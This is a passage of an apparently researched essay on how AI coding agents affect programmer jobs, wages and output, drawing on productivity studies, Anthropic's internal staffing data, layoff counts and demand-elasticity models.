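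Wages offer some evidence that established workers gain. Davis compared 205 US occupations by their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. One standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points slower in occupations with no premium, and about 0.2 points faster in those at the 90th percentile of the premium. These differences are small, and they are only correlations. Pay in computer systems design rose 16.7% from late 2022, against 7.5% nationally, while employment there fell 5%. But average pay in a sector also rises when it stops hiring its lowest-paid workers, even if nobody gets a raise.

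Optimists can respond to the distribution claim by arguing that competition will pass most of the savings on to software users, and that a society with larger total gains can afford to compensate those who lose. Software prices and the profits of software companies and AI vendors should show whether the savings reach users. The harm to newcomers is harder to measure, because researchers would have to follow the earnings of people who wanted to become programmers for ten years or more, including those who never got a job in the field.

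## The view that expert programmers will be displaced too

Optimists and critics of coding agents mostly agree that companies will keep needing experienced programmers. Others think this need will last only a few years. They argue that agents make experts more productive today because agents can't yet do the whole job, and that once agents can, they will displace experts as well as beginners.

### From help to replacement

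The argument begins with the growing length of the tasks that agents can finish alone. By June 2026 this length was doubling every four months instead of every seven, according to Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code*, an essay about the Anthropic report *When AI Builds Itself*. At that pace, an agent that can finish a one-day task now will be able to finish an eight-day task a year from now.

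Specification and review are tasks too, so agents may learn to do them. Anthropic already has an AI reviewer screen every proposed change to its code. In a test on the bugs behind past failures of the company's claude.ai website, the reviewer caught about a third. Claude's success rate on open-ended engineering tasks, where the agent has to do some of the specifying itself, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

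The last part of the argument is about money. A company has reason to pay for human review only while it saves more than it costs, that is, while

*pqL* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an agent's change contains a serious error, *q* is the share of such errors that a human reviewer catches, *L* is what an error costs the company and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose 2% of changes at the bookkeeping firm contain a serious error, each error costs $10,000, and a $90 review catches 60% of them. Human review then saves $120 per change on average. If an AI reviewer first removes a third of the errors, human review saves only $80, and the firm is better off without it. An AI reviewer can therefore displace a person while being much worse at the job. In payment software, where an error might cost $1 million, the same review would pay until the error rate fell below 0.015%. Experts would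 lose review work gradually, starting with software in which mistakes are cheap.

An agent that can handle longer tasks won't necessarily make fewer errors, which is the weak point in this argument. An agent with a time horizon of a month would still fail at half of all month-long projects, so reviewers would have more to do.

Agents have already overtaken experts in one demanding specialty, making programs run faster. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to speed it up. According to Live in the Future, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of a later Anthropic study, reports that the change hit performance engineers, who do this work, especially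 hard. One interviewee said it altered the team's hiring needs almost overnight. But speed is unusually easy to measure, so an agent can try many versions and keep the fastest, whereas no such score exists for whether a booking program suits a clinic.

Live in the Future also calculates how many jobs could be lost. About 2.37 million Americans work in software development and computer design, and Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2024. If every company matched that increase and demand for software stayed the same, 296,250 people could do the work. If output per programmer rises by a factor *m* and demand for software by a factor *D*, the number of jobs is multiplied by *D*/*m*. But merged code is a poor measure of *m*. Demirer and colleagues found a 30% rise in releases, which at constant demand would eliminate 23% of jobs instead of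 the 87% implied by merged code. The essay also acknowledges that demand won't stay constant.

### What Amodei and McCrory expect

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the best-known forecasts of this kind, though he has changed his emphasis several times. Lichtenberg (2026) lists them in order in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which was mainly a warning for beginners. In a January 2026 essay he went further, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people from the lower levels of skill upward, so experience would only delay a programmer's displacement. He used coding as an example, according to Ojha in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*,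 because models had gone from mediocre programmers to strong and then very strong ones.

By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. This is Brooks's formula with nine tenths of the work gone. Employment then holds steady if demand for the work grows tenfold, but if AI automates 99%, demand has to grow a hundredfold. Amodei also cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so the economy may not adjust smoothly, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. In June he wrote that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted to give governments and companies time to prepare, according to the Associated Press story by Huamani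 (2026), *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is less worried. In July 2026 he reviewed 18 months of the company's research and found no material effect of AI on US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. Workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude had not fared worse than others, and McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He attributed this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. Every occupation in the Labor Department's database includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and users who know their field well succeed more often and recover better from its mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that McCrory had argued in January that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, which makes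 human oversight "that much more valuable".

McCrory's comparison is a better test for experts than for beginners, because unemployment figures by occupation leave out graduates who never found a first job. But it groups programmers with everyone else in exposed jobs, so a rise in unemployment among programmers alone could go unnoticed. Borri and colleagues looked at job postings instead. They estimated each public company's exposure to agents from how its share price moved with agent use, then tracked its postings after the release of Claude Code 2.0. Exposure one standard deviation higher predicted 4.5% lower growth in postings for non-senior jobs over six months, but no statistically significant change for senior ones. These postings also cover all occupations, not just programming.

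The two men's forecasts could both be right. Amodei's five years run until May 2030, while McCrory was looking one year ahead. McCrory also accepts that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI has softened, and that much more drastic changes could follow if AI begins to automate innovation. They differ mainly on whether the gaps in AI's abilities will last. McCrory's evidence shows that experts were still valuable in mid-2026, which Amodei's forecast allows for.

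### What happened inside Anthropic

Anthropic has also studied its own staff, who use agents unusually heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which McCrory co-wrote, found that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9%, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%. In an April 2026 survey quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

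Yet Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell only from 61% to 56% of its employees. If these changes cover roughly the same period, the number of junior technical employees almost doubled and the number of more senior ones tripled. So the company that has gone furthest with coding agents now employs many more experts than before. Co-founder Jack Clark said Anthropic was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

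Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). A company growing that fast can automate most of its work and still need more people, but few other companies could do the same. With the same agents, a bookkeeping firm whose sales grow 5% a year might employ fewer senior staff.

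Code commits per engineer rose fivefold in six months, but Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code isn't necessarily better code or better for the business. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new tools. This rules out fixed differences between employees as the explanation, but people may also adopt new tools when they have more to produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Such pressure could by itself raise the number of commits.

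By August, agents directed by employees were logging six hours for every hour of human work. This ratio assumes a 40-hour week for people and excludes only waits longer than 30 minutes, so shorter pauses seem to count as agent work. Those pauses may be considerable, because waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. This waiting gives companies a strong reason to try removing the person, even if optimists take it as proof that agents still depend on people. Without the waits, the same session could finish up to five times as fast.

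Anthropic sells these agents and was preparing to list on the stock market when it published the study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the study's motives and framing. The staffing shares are harder to exaggerate than the productivity figures and less flattering to the company. Wilmers and colleagues admit that the company's measures to protect its staff don't help people it never hires.

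### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Outside Anthropic, layoff announcements appear to offer the most direct evidence, because companies often give reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into three prominent cases from 2026:

| Company and month | Jobs cut | What its leader said | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, February | 4,000 | AI makes smaller, flatter teams possible | Headcount had more than tripled during the pandemic, and the company was under financial pressure |
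| Snap, April | About 1,000 | AI was the main reason, and wrote 65% of new code | An activist investor had demanded cuts, and 150 jobs of many kinds went in the augmented reality division |
| Intuit, May | 3,000 | "None of it had to do with AI" | Intuit announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI alongside the cuts, and the press connected the two |

The first two look like AI washing, in which a company blames AI for cuts made largely for other reasons. Investors may take AI as a sign of progress, which makes it a more appealing explanation than falling sales. In a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 59% of US hiring managers admitted they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial constraints. But a firm can have mixed motives. Block may have hired too many people and then used its managers' beliefs about AI to decide how many to let go.

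Many job cuts do rest on such beliefs. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said their organizations had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, asks companies that plan AI layoffs whether they have a tested system ready to take over the work, and nine times out of ten they don't. AI is in one sense the cause of these layoffs, but they reflect what executives expect and so aren't evidence of what agents can do.

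Companies can also understate the role of AI. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox for AI to the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, and its 46 layoffs were 0.2% of the total of about 25,000. Narayanan and Kapoor treat these filings as evidence against an AI layoff wave, if the filings are accurate. An executive who praises AI to investors may still leave the box blank because state officials and former employees can read the form.

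Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains that the total includes only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI. It therefore includes layoffs wrongly blamed on AI, known as AI washing, but omits hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. In June, Goldman estimated from a model that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, so the layoff count may well miss more than it wrongly includes. Both figures cover many occupations besides programming.

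The monthly number of job cuts blamed on AI swings too much to reflect changes in what agents can do. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. Agents did not get worse over the summer, but companies may have finished their restructuring or changed how they explained it. Challenger's figures don't show which of these happened.

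Other job losses are hard to classify even with perfect information. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm has suggested that spending on AI may eliminate jobs even when AI doesn't take over their tasks, for instance when a company cuts staff to pay for data centers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Stack Overflow, which laid off workers after programmers began taking their questions to AI instead. AI removed much of the demand for the company's product, though no agent did the jobs of the workers who were laid off.

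Layoffs are still a better measure of displacement among experts than among beginners, because experts have jobs to lose. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found that workers aged 35 and over suffer most when AI displaces them, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This shows that experience does not make a layoff easier, but it is little evidence of how often experienced programmers are laid off.

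### Why companies might keep people anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor think better agents won't displace experts, because deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result will remain human work. Some of the reasons for this claim are more durable than others.

Catching an agent's mistakes is the least durable of an expert programmer's skills. Narayanan and Kapoor write that unsupervised agents would threaten a software company's existence because "today's AI is so unreliable". McCrory's point that knowledgeable users recover better when Claude makes a mistake also depends on this unreliability. If agents rarely make mistakes, the skill loses most of its value, except where one error could be ruinous.

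A more capable agent would still lack the experts' tacit knowledge of their systems and customers. But companies can give agents more to read, and at Anthropic this is already changing how people work. Wilmers and colleagues describe work in unlogged meetings and private messages as "discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". As staff write down more of what they know, less of it is known only to them. Experts' protection from displacement therefore depends on how much information agents can access, which employers control, as well as on how capable the agents are.

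Law could keep people in the process even if agents rarely erred, depending on the kind of law. Liability makes a company pay for harm to others, which raises *L* in the formula above. A clinic that would have to compensate patients for leaked records has more reason to pay for human review, but it still has no financial reason to continue the review once the error rate is low enough. A rule that a qualified person must approve each release would apply at any error rate. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society can choose such rules, but companies that compete on cost would have an incentive to weaken the rules or approve changes without reading them.

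Even with a perfect agent, people would still have to decide what they want from software. Somebody has to choose whether the bookkeeping firm should favor small customers over large ones, or accept slower exports for better privacy. But the owner or an accountant could make these decisions without a programmer if the agent explained the consequences clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor bet that this won't happen, because past attempts to let everyone program failed for lack of judgment, not knowledge of syntax. However, a much better agent could question a vague request or warn about its effects, which those earlier tools could not do. Competition may still push people toward harder decisions, but that protects experts only as long as they improve on what the agent would have chosen alone.

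Even where a person must stay responsible for software, one person may be enough for a great deal of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's crane still has an operator, but it replaces many people who would have carried the load. The number of experts a company needs depends on how much each can properly check, which is *φ* in Demirer and colleagues' model. If agents learned to test and explain their changes so well that a reviewer could check thirty an hour instead of three, the same amount of software would need a tenth of the review time.

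## How much more software programmers produce with agents

Programmers who adopt coding agents write several times as much code as before and open about twice as many pull requests. But they release only somewhat more software, and there is little sign so far that people use more of it. Researchers who disagree about how agents affect productivity have often measured different stages, from code written to software used.

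### From lines of code to releases

The broadest evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They couldn't control who used which tool, so they matched each developer who adopted one with a similar developer who did not, and compared how their activity changed.

People often try a new tool when they are about to be busy anyway, which would make any tool look effective. Each matched developer therefore needed to have opened a pull request exactly one year before the adoption date and to have been about as active as the adopter over the previous twelve weeks. The earlier date was used because many programmers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 may have used it without leaving a trace in public records.

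The table shows how much more developers did each week, compared with their own average before adoption. The figures cover weeks 21 to 30, after the first rush of experimenting.

| Weekly activity | Autocomplete | Agent beside the programmer | Agent working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
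| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with the first kind of agent added, and 180% with both kinds. Nobody observed the 180% rise in a single group, because the autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from those who adopted agents in 2025.

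The 180% is also an average of individual percentages, so it overstates the growth in total commits. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. With agents that work beside them, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. Weighting each quarter by its usual output lowers the gain from these agents from 109% to about 70%.

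Matching can't remove every difference between people who adopt a tool and people who don't. To see how much might remain, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had a burst of activity that soon faded. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs with everything they need to run, settled at 23% more commits. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, so the economists treat 23% as an upper limit on the error from people adopting tools at busy times. The timing also suggests that the agents caused the gain. Activity among adopters and their matches rose and fell together before adoption, and the gain among the earliest Claude Code users jumped after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025.

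The figure for releases is the least certain. Most developers publish none in a typical week, so the figure is based on a minority, such as 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code adopters. Releases rose 29% in that group but hardly at all among adopters of Codex or of the agent in GitHub's editor tools. Releases also vary in size, so counting them would miss the change if a team kept publishing one version a month but put twice as much into each.

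The study has two larger limitations. It covers only public code, so it leaves out the software that companies write for their own use. When the economists checked their method against GitHub's internal records for November 2025, it had detected only 24% of the people who used autonomous agents, but 73% of their agent use. The economists could also judge the code's quality only indirectly, from how many people downloaded or rated new apps.

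### Why ten times the code gives a quarter more output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. How much of a gain carries over to the next stage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low, so extra code mostly can't make up for a shortage of reviewers.

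A version with a single stage shows why. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the amount of human effort and *Y* the finished output:

*Y* = (0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights of 0.5 are illustrative. At the start, *X* and *H* are both 1, so *Y* is 1. Suppose an agent doubles the code and human effort stays the same. *X*⁻³ falls to 1/8, the sum in the brackets falls to 0.5625, and *Y* rises to 1.21, a gain of 21%. With ten times the code, *X*⁻³ is 1/1,000, the sum is 0.5005, and *Y* is 1.26. No amount of code can bring the sum below 0.5, the part that comes from people, so output cannot rise by more than 26%.

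Human effort becomes more valuable as the amount of code grows. With ten times the code, doubling *H* would raise *Y* from 1.26 to 2.51. This illustrates the optimists' point about experts, but it holds only while the human work needs a person.

The economists estimate a weight of 0.75 for the output of the previous stage, and a gain in code must pass through five such stages before it reaches a release. With these values, the 228% gain in code from autocomplete shrinks to 54% for files, 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases. These figures are close to the gains in the table because the economists chose the two values to fit those gains. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% in this model. Agents that work beside the programmer raised releases by 20%, so these agents probably help at later stages too. Demirer and colleagues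 expect the bottleneck to move to later stages as agents improve.

The calculation also keeps human effort fixed, but programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Companies can reassign staff in a similar way. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests smaller teams for writing code and more people for merging, releasing and maintaining it.

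Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates a much larger gain from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code as before. Under every economic model in the analysis, agents have more than doubled each researcher's total output. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and agents tend to write wordier code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

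### More apps, but no more use of them

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps, because an app that appears in a store has been through every stage of production. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the monthly number of new apps had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. Only SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

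The number of new apps grew, but their total use did not. The economists added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were about the same in 2025 as in 2024 for Apple and Google, and kept falling for Chrome. SourceForge had no comparable data. The share of new apps with almost no users also grew. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% at Apple, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

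Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought users no large benefit, whether through new hits, many niche products or a better choice among similar apps. The evidence against new hits is good, but the argument about choice is weaker, because if the number of apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with an audience still grows by a third. They acknowledge that three months is a short time, that downloads are a poor measure of value, and that good apps may be getting lost among the new ones.

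The flat totals are strong evidence against the prediction that agents will produce a wave of popular consumer apps. They provide little information about custom software, because a program written for one dental practice never appears in an app store.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence from inside a company. It studied a software firm with several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced a goal that within a year engineers would use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The firm put no limit on what they could spend on AI tools. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

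The firm reached its goal in the tenth month. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%, but it is less clear how much of this came from AI. Comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a control for whatever affected everyone that month, gives a gain of 46%. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once and could be due to better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI. The effect of AI at this firm is therefore probably between 46% and 109%.

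A target like this gives engineers a reason to split one change into three. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, although wordier code may account for some of that growth. Features and bug fixes also increased more than routine changes did, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how useful the changes were.

Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 12% at first, and the gain grew with use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while the lightest users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. Output rose 44% in codebases created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure is not statistically significant. This difference matters for banks, insurers and governments, because much of their code is far older. The researchers regard their results as an upper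 bound for the industry, because the firm they studied had many new projects and paid for whatever tools its engineers wanted. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the firm's pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The firm got around the limit in the formula above by letting software do part of *H*. Whether it really doubled its output depends on how good the automated review was.

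### Why trials have become harder to run

Randomized trials provide better evidence of whether AI causes a change in productivity. The best known is METR's from early 2025, in which sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, although the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, as *IACDM* (2026) recounts.

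That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the developers used AI models that are several generations old. Even at the time, METR (2025) suspected that it might not be safe to conclude that AI slows down developers. It was much more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, which is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers report their own gains.

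METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to the time either group took.

METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of the gain and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how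 long each task had taken.

Records of finished work avoid these problems but have others. The research group Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. By these estimates, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. But nobody timed an engineer doing the same work, and OpenAI's staff probably use agents better than most programmers.

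### Do beginners or experts gain more?

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports three early field experiments in which companies gave autocomplete to randomly chosen developers. Their output rose by roughly 26%, and less experienced developers gained the most. The larger gains of developers who are less active on GitHub seem to fit this pattern, but activity is a poor substitute for experience, because a senior engineer who rarely works on public code counts as inactive.

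Studies of agents have found either that experienced programmers benefit more or that experience makes no clear difference. *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (Sarkar, 2026) found that output rose 35% to 40% with agents at companies that use Cursor. More experienced programmers accepted more of the agents' code, which suggests that they give better instructions or choose more suitable tasks, but accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean gaining more from it. At the firm that doubled its pull requests, He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between levels of engineers, although adopting AI raised output by 27% in the lowest tier and 42% among senior engineers. Managers' output rose 86%, probably because many of them had written little code before.

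*Who Is Using AI to Code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) found that the gains from AI went mostly to experienced developers, even though its data end in 2024, before agents became common. This complicates the idea that autocomplete helps beginners and agents help experts. Unlike Cui and colleagues, Daniotti and colleagues observed people who had chosen to use AI, and experienced programmers may have known better when to use it.

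Agents may still shift the advantage toward experts, because specifying tasks and checking results depend more on experience than writing code does. Counts of pull requests may also overstate what beginners contribute, because they include each change but don't subtract the time a senior colleague spends reviewing it. In another study that He and colleagues cite, AI increased the output of open-source projects but left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. A company can therefore gain less from giving a junior an agent than the junior's pull request count suggests, which may affect whom it hires.

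### Defects, security flaws and maintenance

At the firm that He and colleagues studied, developers did not undo a larger share of changes after adopting AI, and the share declined slightly for the company as a whole. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is a weak test for smaller problems because programmers undo a change only after someone notices that it is bad, and they fix many bugs without undoing anything.

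*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, summarizes figures from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Some increase in bugs per developer is natural when each developer writes more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is more worrying, because that measure already accounts for the larger number of changes. Faros sells tools for tracking engineering teams, so it benefits if companies worry about these problems, and its figures don't show what would have happened without AI.

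Many changes also get little scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people had written with AI and found that nobody except the author had reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged ones. Contributors who had written little of a project's existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than core members did, but waited longer than core members when they wrote changes without AI.

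Lack of supervision seems to do the most harm to security. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of agent sessions from which Narayanan and Kapoor took their figures. They used its first release, from April. In the September release, developers keep 59% of the code that agents write, up from 44%, and vibe-coded commits introduce about four times as many security flaws per line as code written by people, down from nine times. Agents may have improved, but the collection also grew from 205 projects to 707 and now includes more agents besides Claude Code, so the change could partly reflect who takes part.

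| Who wrote the committed code | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.12 |
| Person and agent together | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% of lines | 0.47 |

Code that people and agents wrote together was almost as safe as code that people wrote alone. This suggests that the amount of human involvement matters more than whether someone uses an agent, unless people choose vibe coding for riskier kinds of programs. Baumann and colleagues define vibe coding by who wrote the lines, regardless of whether anyone read them. James Russo, who has stopped writing code by hand but reads every change, would count as a vibe coder. The flaw rate for vibe coding may therefore be an average of careful and careless work. The flaw counts come from an automatic scanner, which can raise false alarms and miss real flaws.

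The number of flaws also grows with the amount of code. At these rates, a programmer who switches from writing by hand to vibe coding and produces twice as much code would introduce nearly eight times as many flaws. Vibe coding's share of the sessions rose from under 20% in February to more than 50% in recent months. It costs a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when a person and an agent share the writing.

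The evidence on maintenance is mixed. He and colleagues cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up temporarily, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. Another study they cite found that programmers rewrite or delete agents' code more often than human code. But *Echoes of AI* (Borg and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment in which developers extended programs that others had written with or without AI, found that the programs written with AI were no harder to change. People had written those programs together with AI, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone and nobody read. Companies often keep a program for ten or twenty years, and agents have been in wide use for less than two, so their long-term effect on maintenance is not yet known.

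## Whether cheaper software means more work for programmers

Programmers who use agents release perhaps 30% more software than before. Their employers could make the same amount of software with fewer people, or make so much more that they have to hire. The outcome depends mainly on how much more software buyers want when it gets cheaper.

### When higher productivity creates jobs

Suppose programmers' wages are the only cost of software, wages stay the same, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost. If agents raise output per programmer by a factor *A*, the price falls to 1/*A* of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* is the same at every price, buyers now want *A*ᵉ times as much software. Each programmer makes *A* times as much, so the number of programmers changes by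 a factor of

*A*ᵉ / *A* = *A*ᵉ⁻¹

If agents double output per programmer, the number of programmers grows by 41% at an elasticity of 1.5 and shrinks by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, the number stays the same because buyers spend the same total on software as before.

A larger productivity gain magnifies the effect on jobs in either direction. A 30% gain, like the rise in releases, would increase jobs by 14% at an elasticity of 1.5 and reduce them by 12% at 0.5.

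Software companies also pay for sales staff, customer support and servers, which raises the bar. Let *s* be programmers' share of the total cost, and suppose each unit of software needs the same amount of everything else as before. A 1% rise in output per programmer then lowers the price by only *s* per cent and raises sales by *es* per cent. Each unit needs 1% less programming, so jobs grow only if *es* is greater than 1, or

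*e* > 1/*s*

If programmers account for half the cost of software, their jobs will grow only if the elasticity of demand exceeds 2. That threshold applies to small productivity gains. Larger gains require a higher elasticity because programming becomes a smaller part of the cost. Doubling output per programmer would lower the price by only a quarter, and jobs would grow only if the elasticity were above 2.4. Programmers who write custom software, where their own time is most of the cost, therefore have better prospects than those at a company that spends heavily on marketing.

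Prices may also fall slowly, because a company can keep its savings as profit until a competitor undercuts it. The next table shows the change in jobs if companies pass on none, half or all of the savings, again assuming that wages are the only cost and output per programmer doubles.

| Elasticity | None passed on | Half passed on | All passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −50% | −42% | −29% |
| 1.5 | −50% | −23% | +41% |
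| 2.5 | −50% | +3% | +183% |

The table shows why jobs could decline for some years even if demand is elastic, though in practice few companies would dismiss half their programmers while they waited for sales to pick up. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, also expect an elastic response to be more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to adapt and develop new products. The delay should be shorter where a company writes software for its own use, since it gets the savings itself and can immediately decide to build more.

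### What the Jevons paradox requires

The Jevons paradox is the same calculation applied to coal. More efficient engines led people to burn more coal, so the elasticity was above 1. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects the same to happen to jobs in law, consulting and finance. Angelo objects that accounting software eliminated bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew, because the growth went to a smaller number of more highly skilled accountants. Demand for an industry's product can therefore be elastic while demand for one of its occupations falls.

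*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds a second condition, that the technology must be a poor substitute for the worker. A coal-fired engine can't run without coal, however efficient it is, but an agent may be able to make some programs without a programmer. In the standard theory of labor demand, cheaper AI increases the employment of the people who work with it only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than the elasticity of substitution between AI and those people. At a price elasticity of 1.5, programmers' employment would rise if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and fall if it were 5, the paper's examples of low and high substitution.

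Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for how easily code can replace human effort is lower than either. If it is right, the people who review, merge and release software would have more work even if demand for software rose only a little as prices fell. Those who used to write the code would benefit only if they could move into that work.

### Cloth, steel and cars

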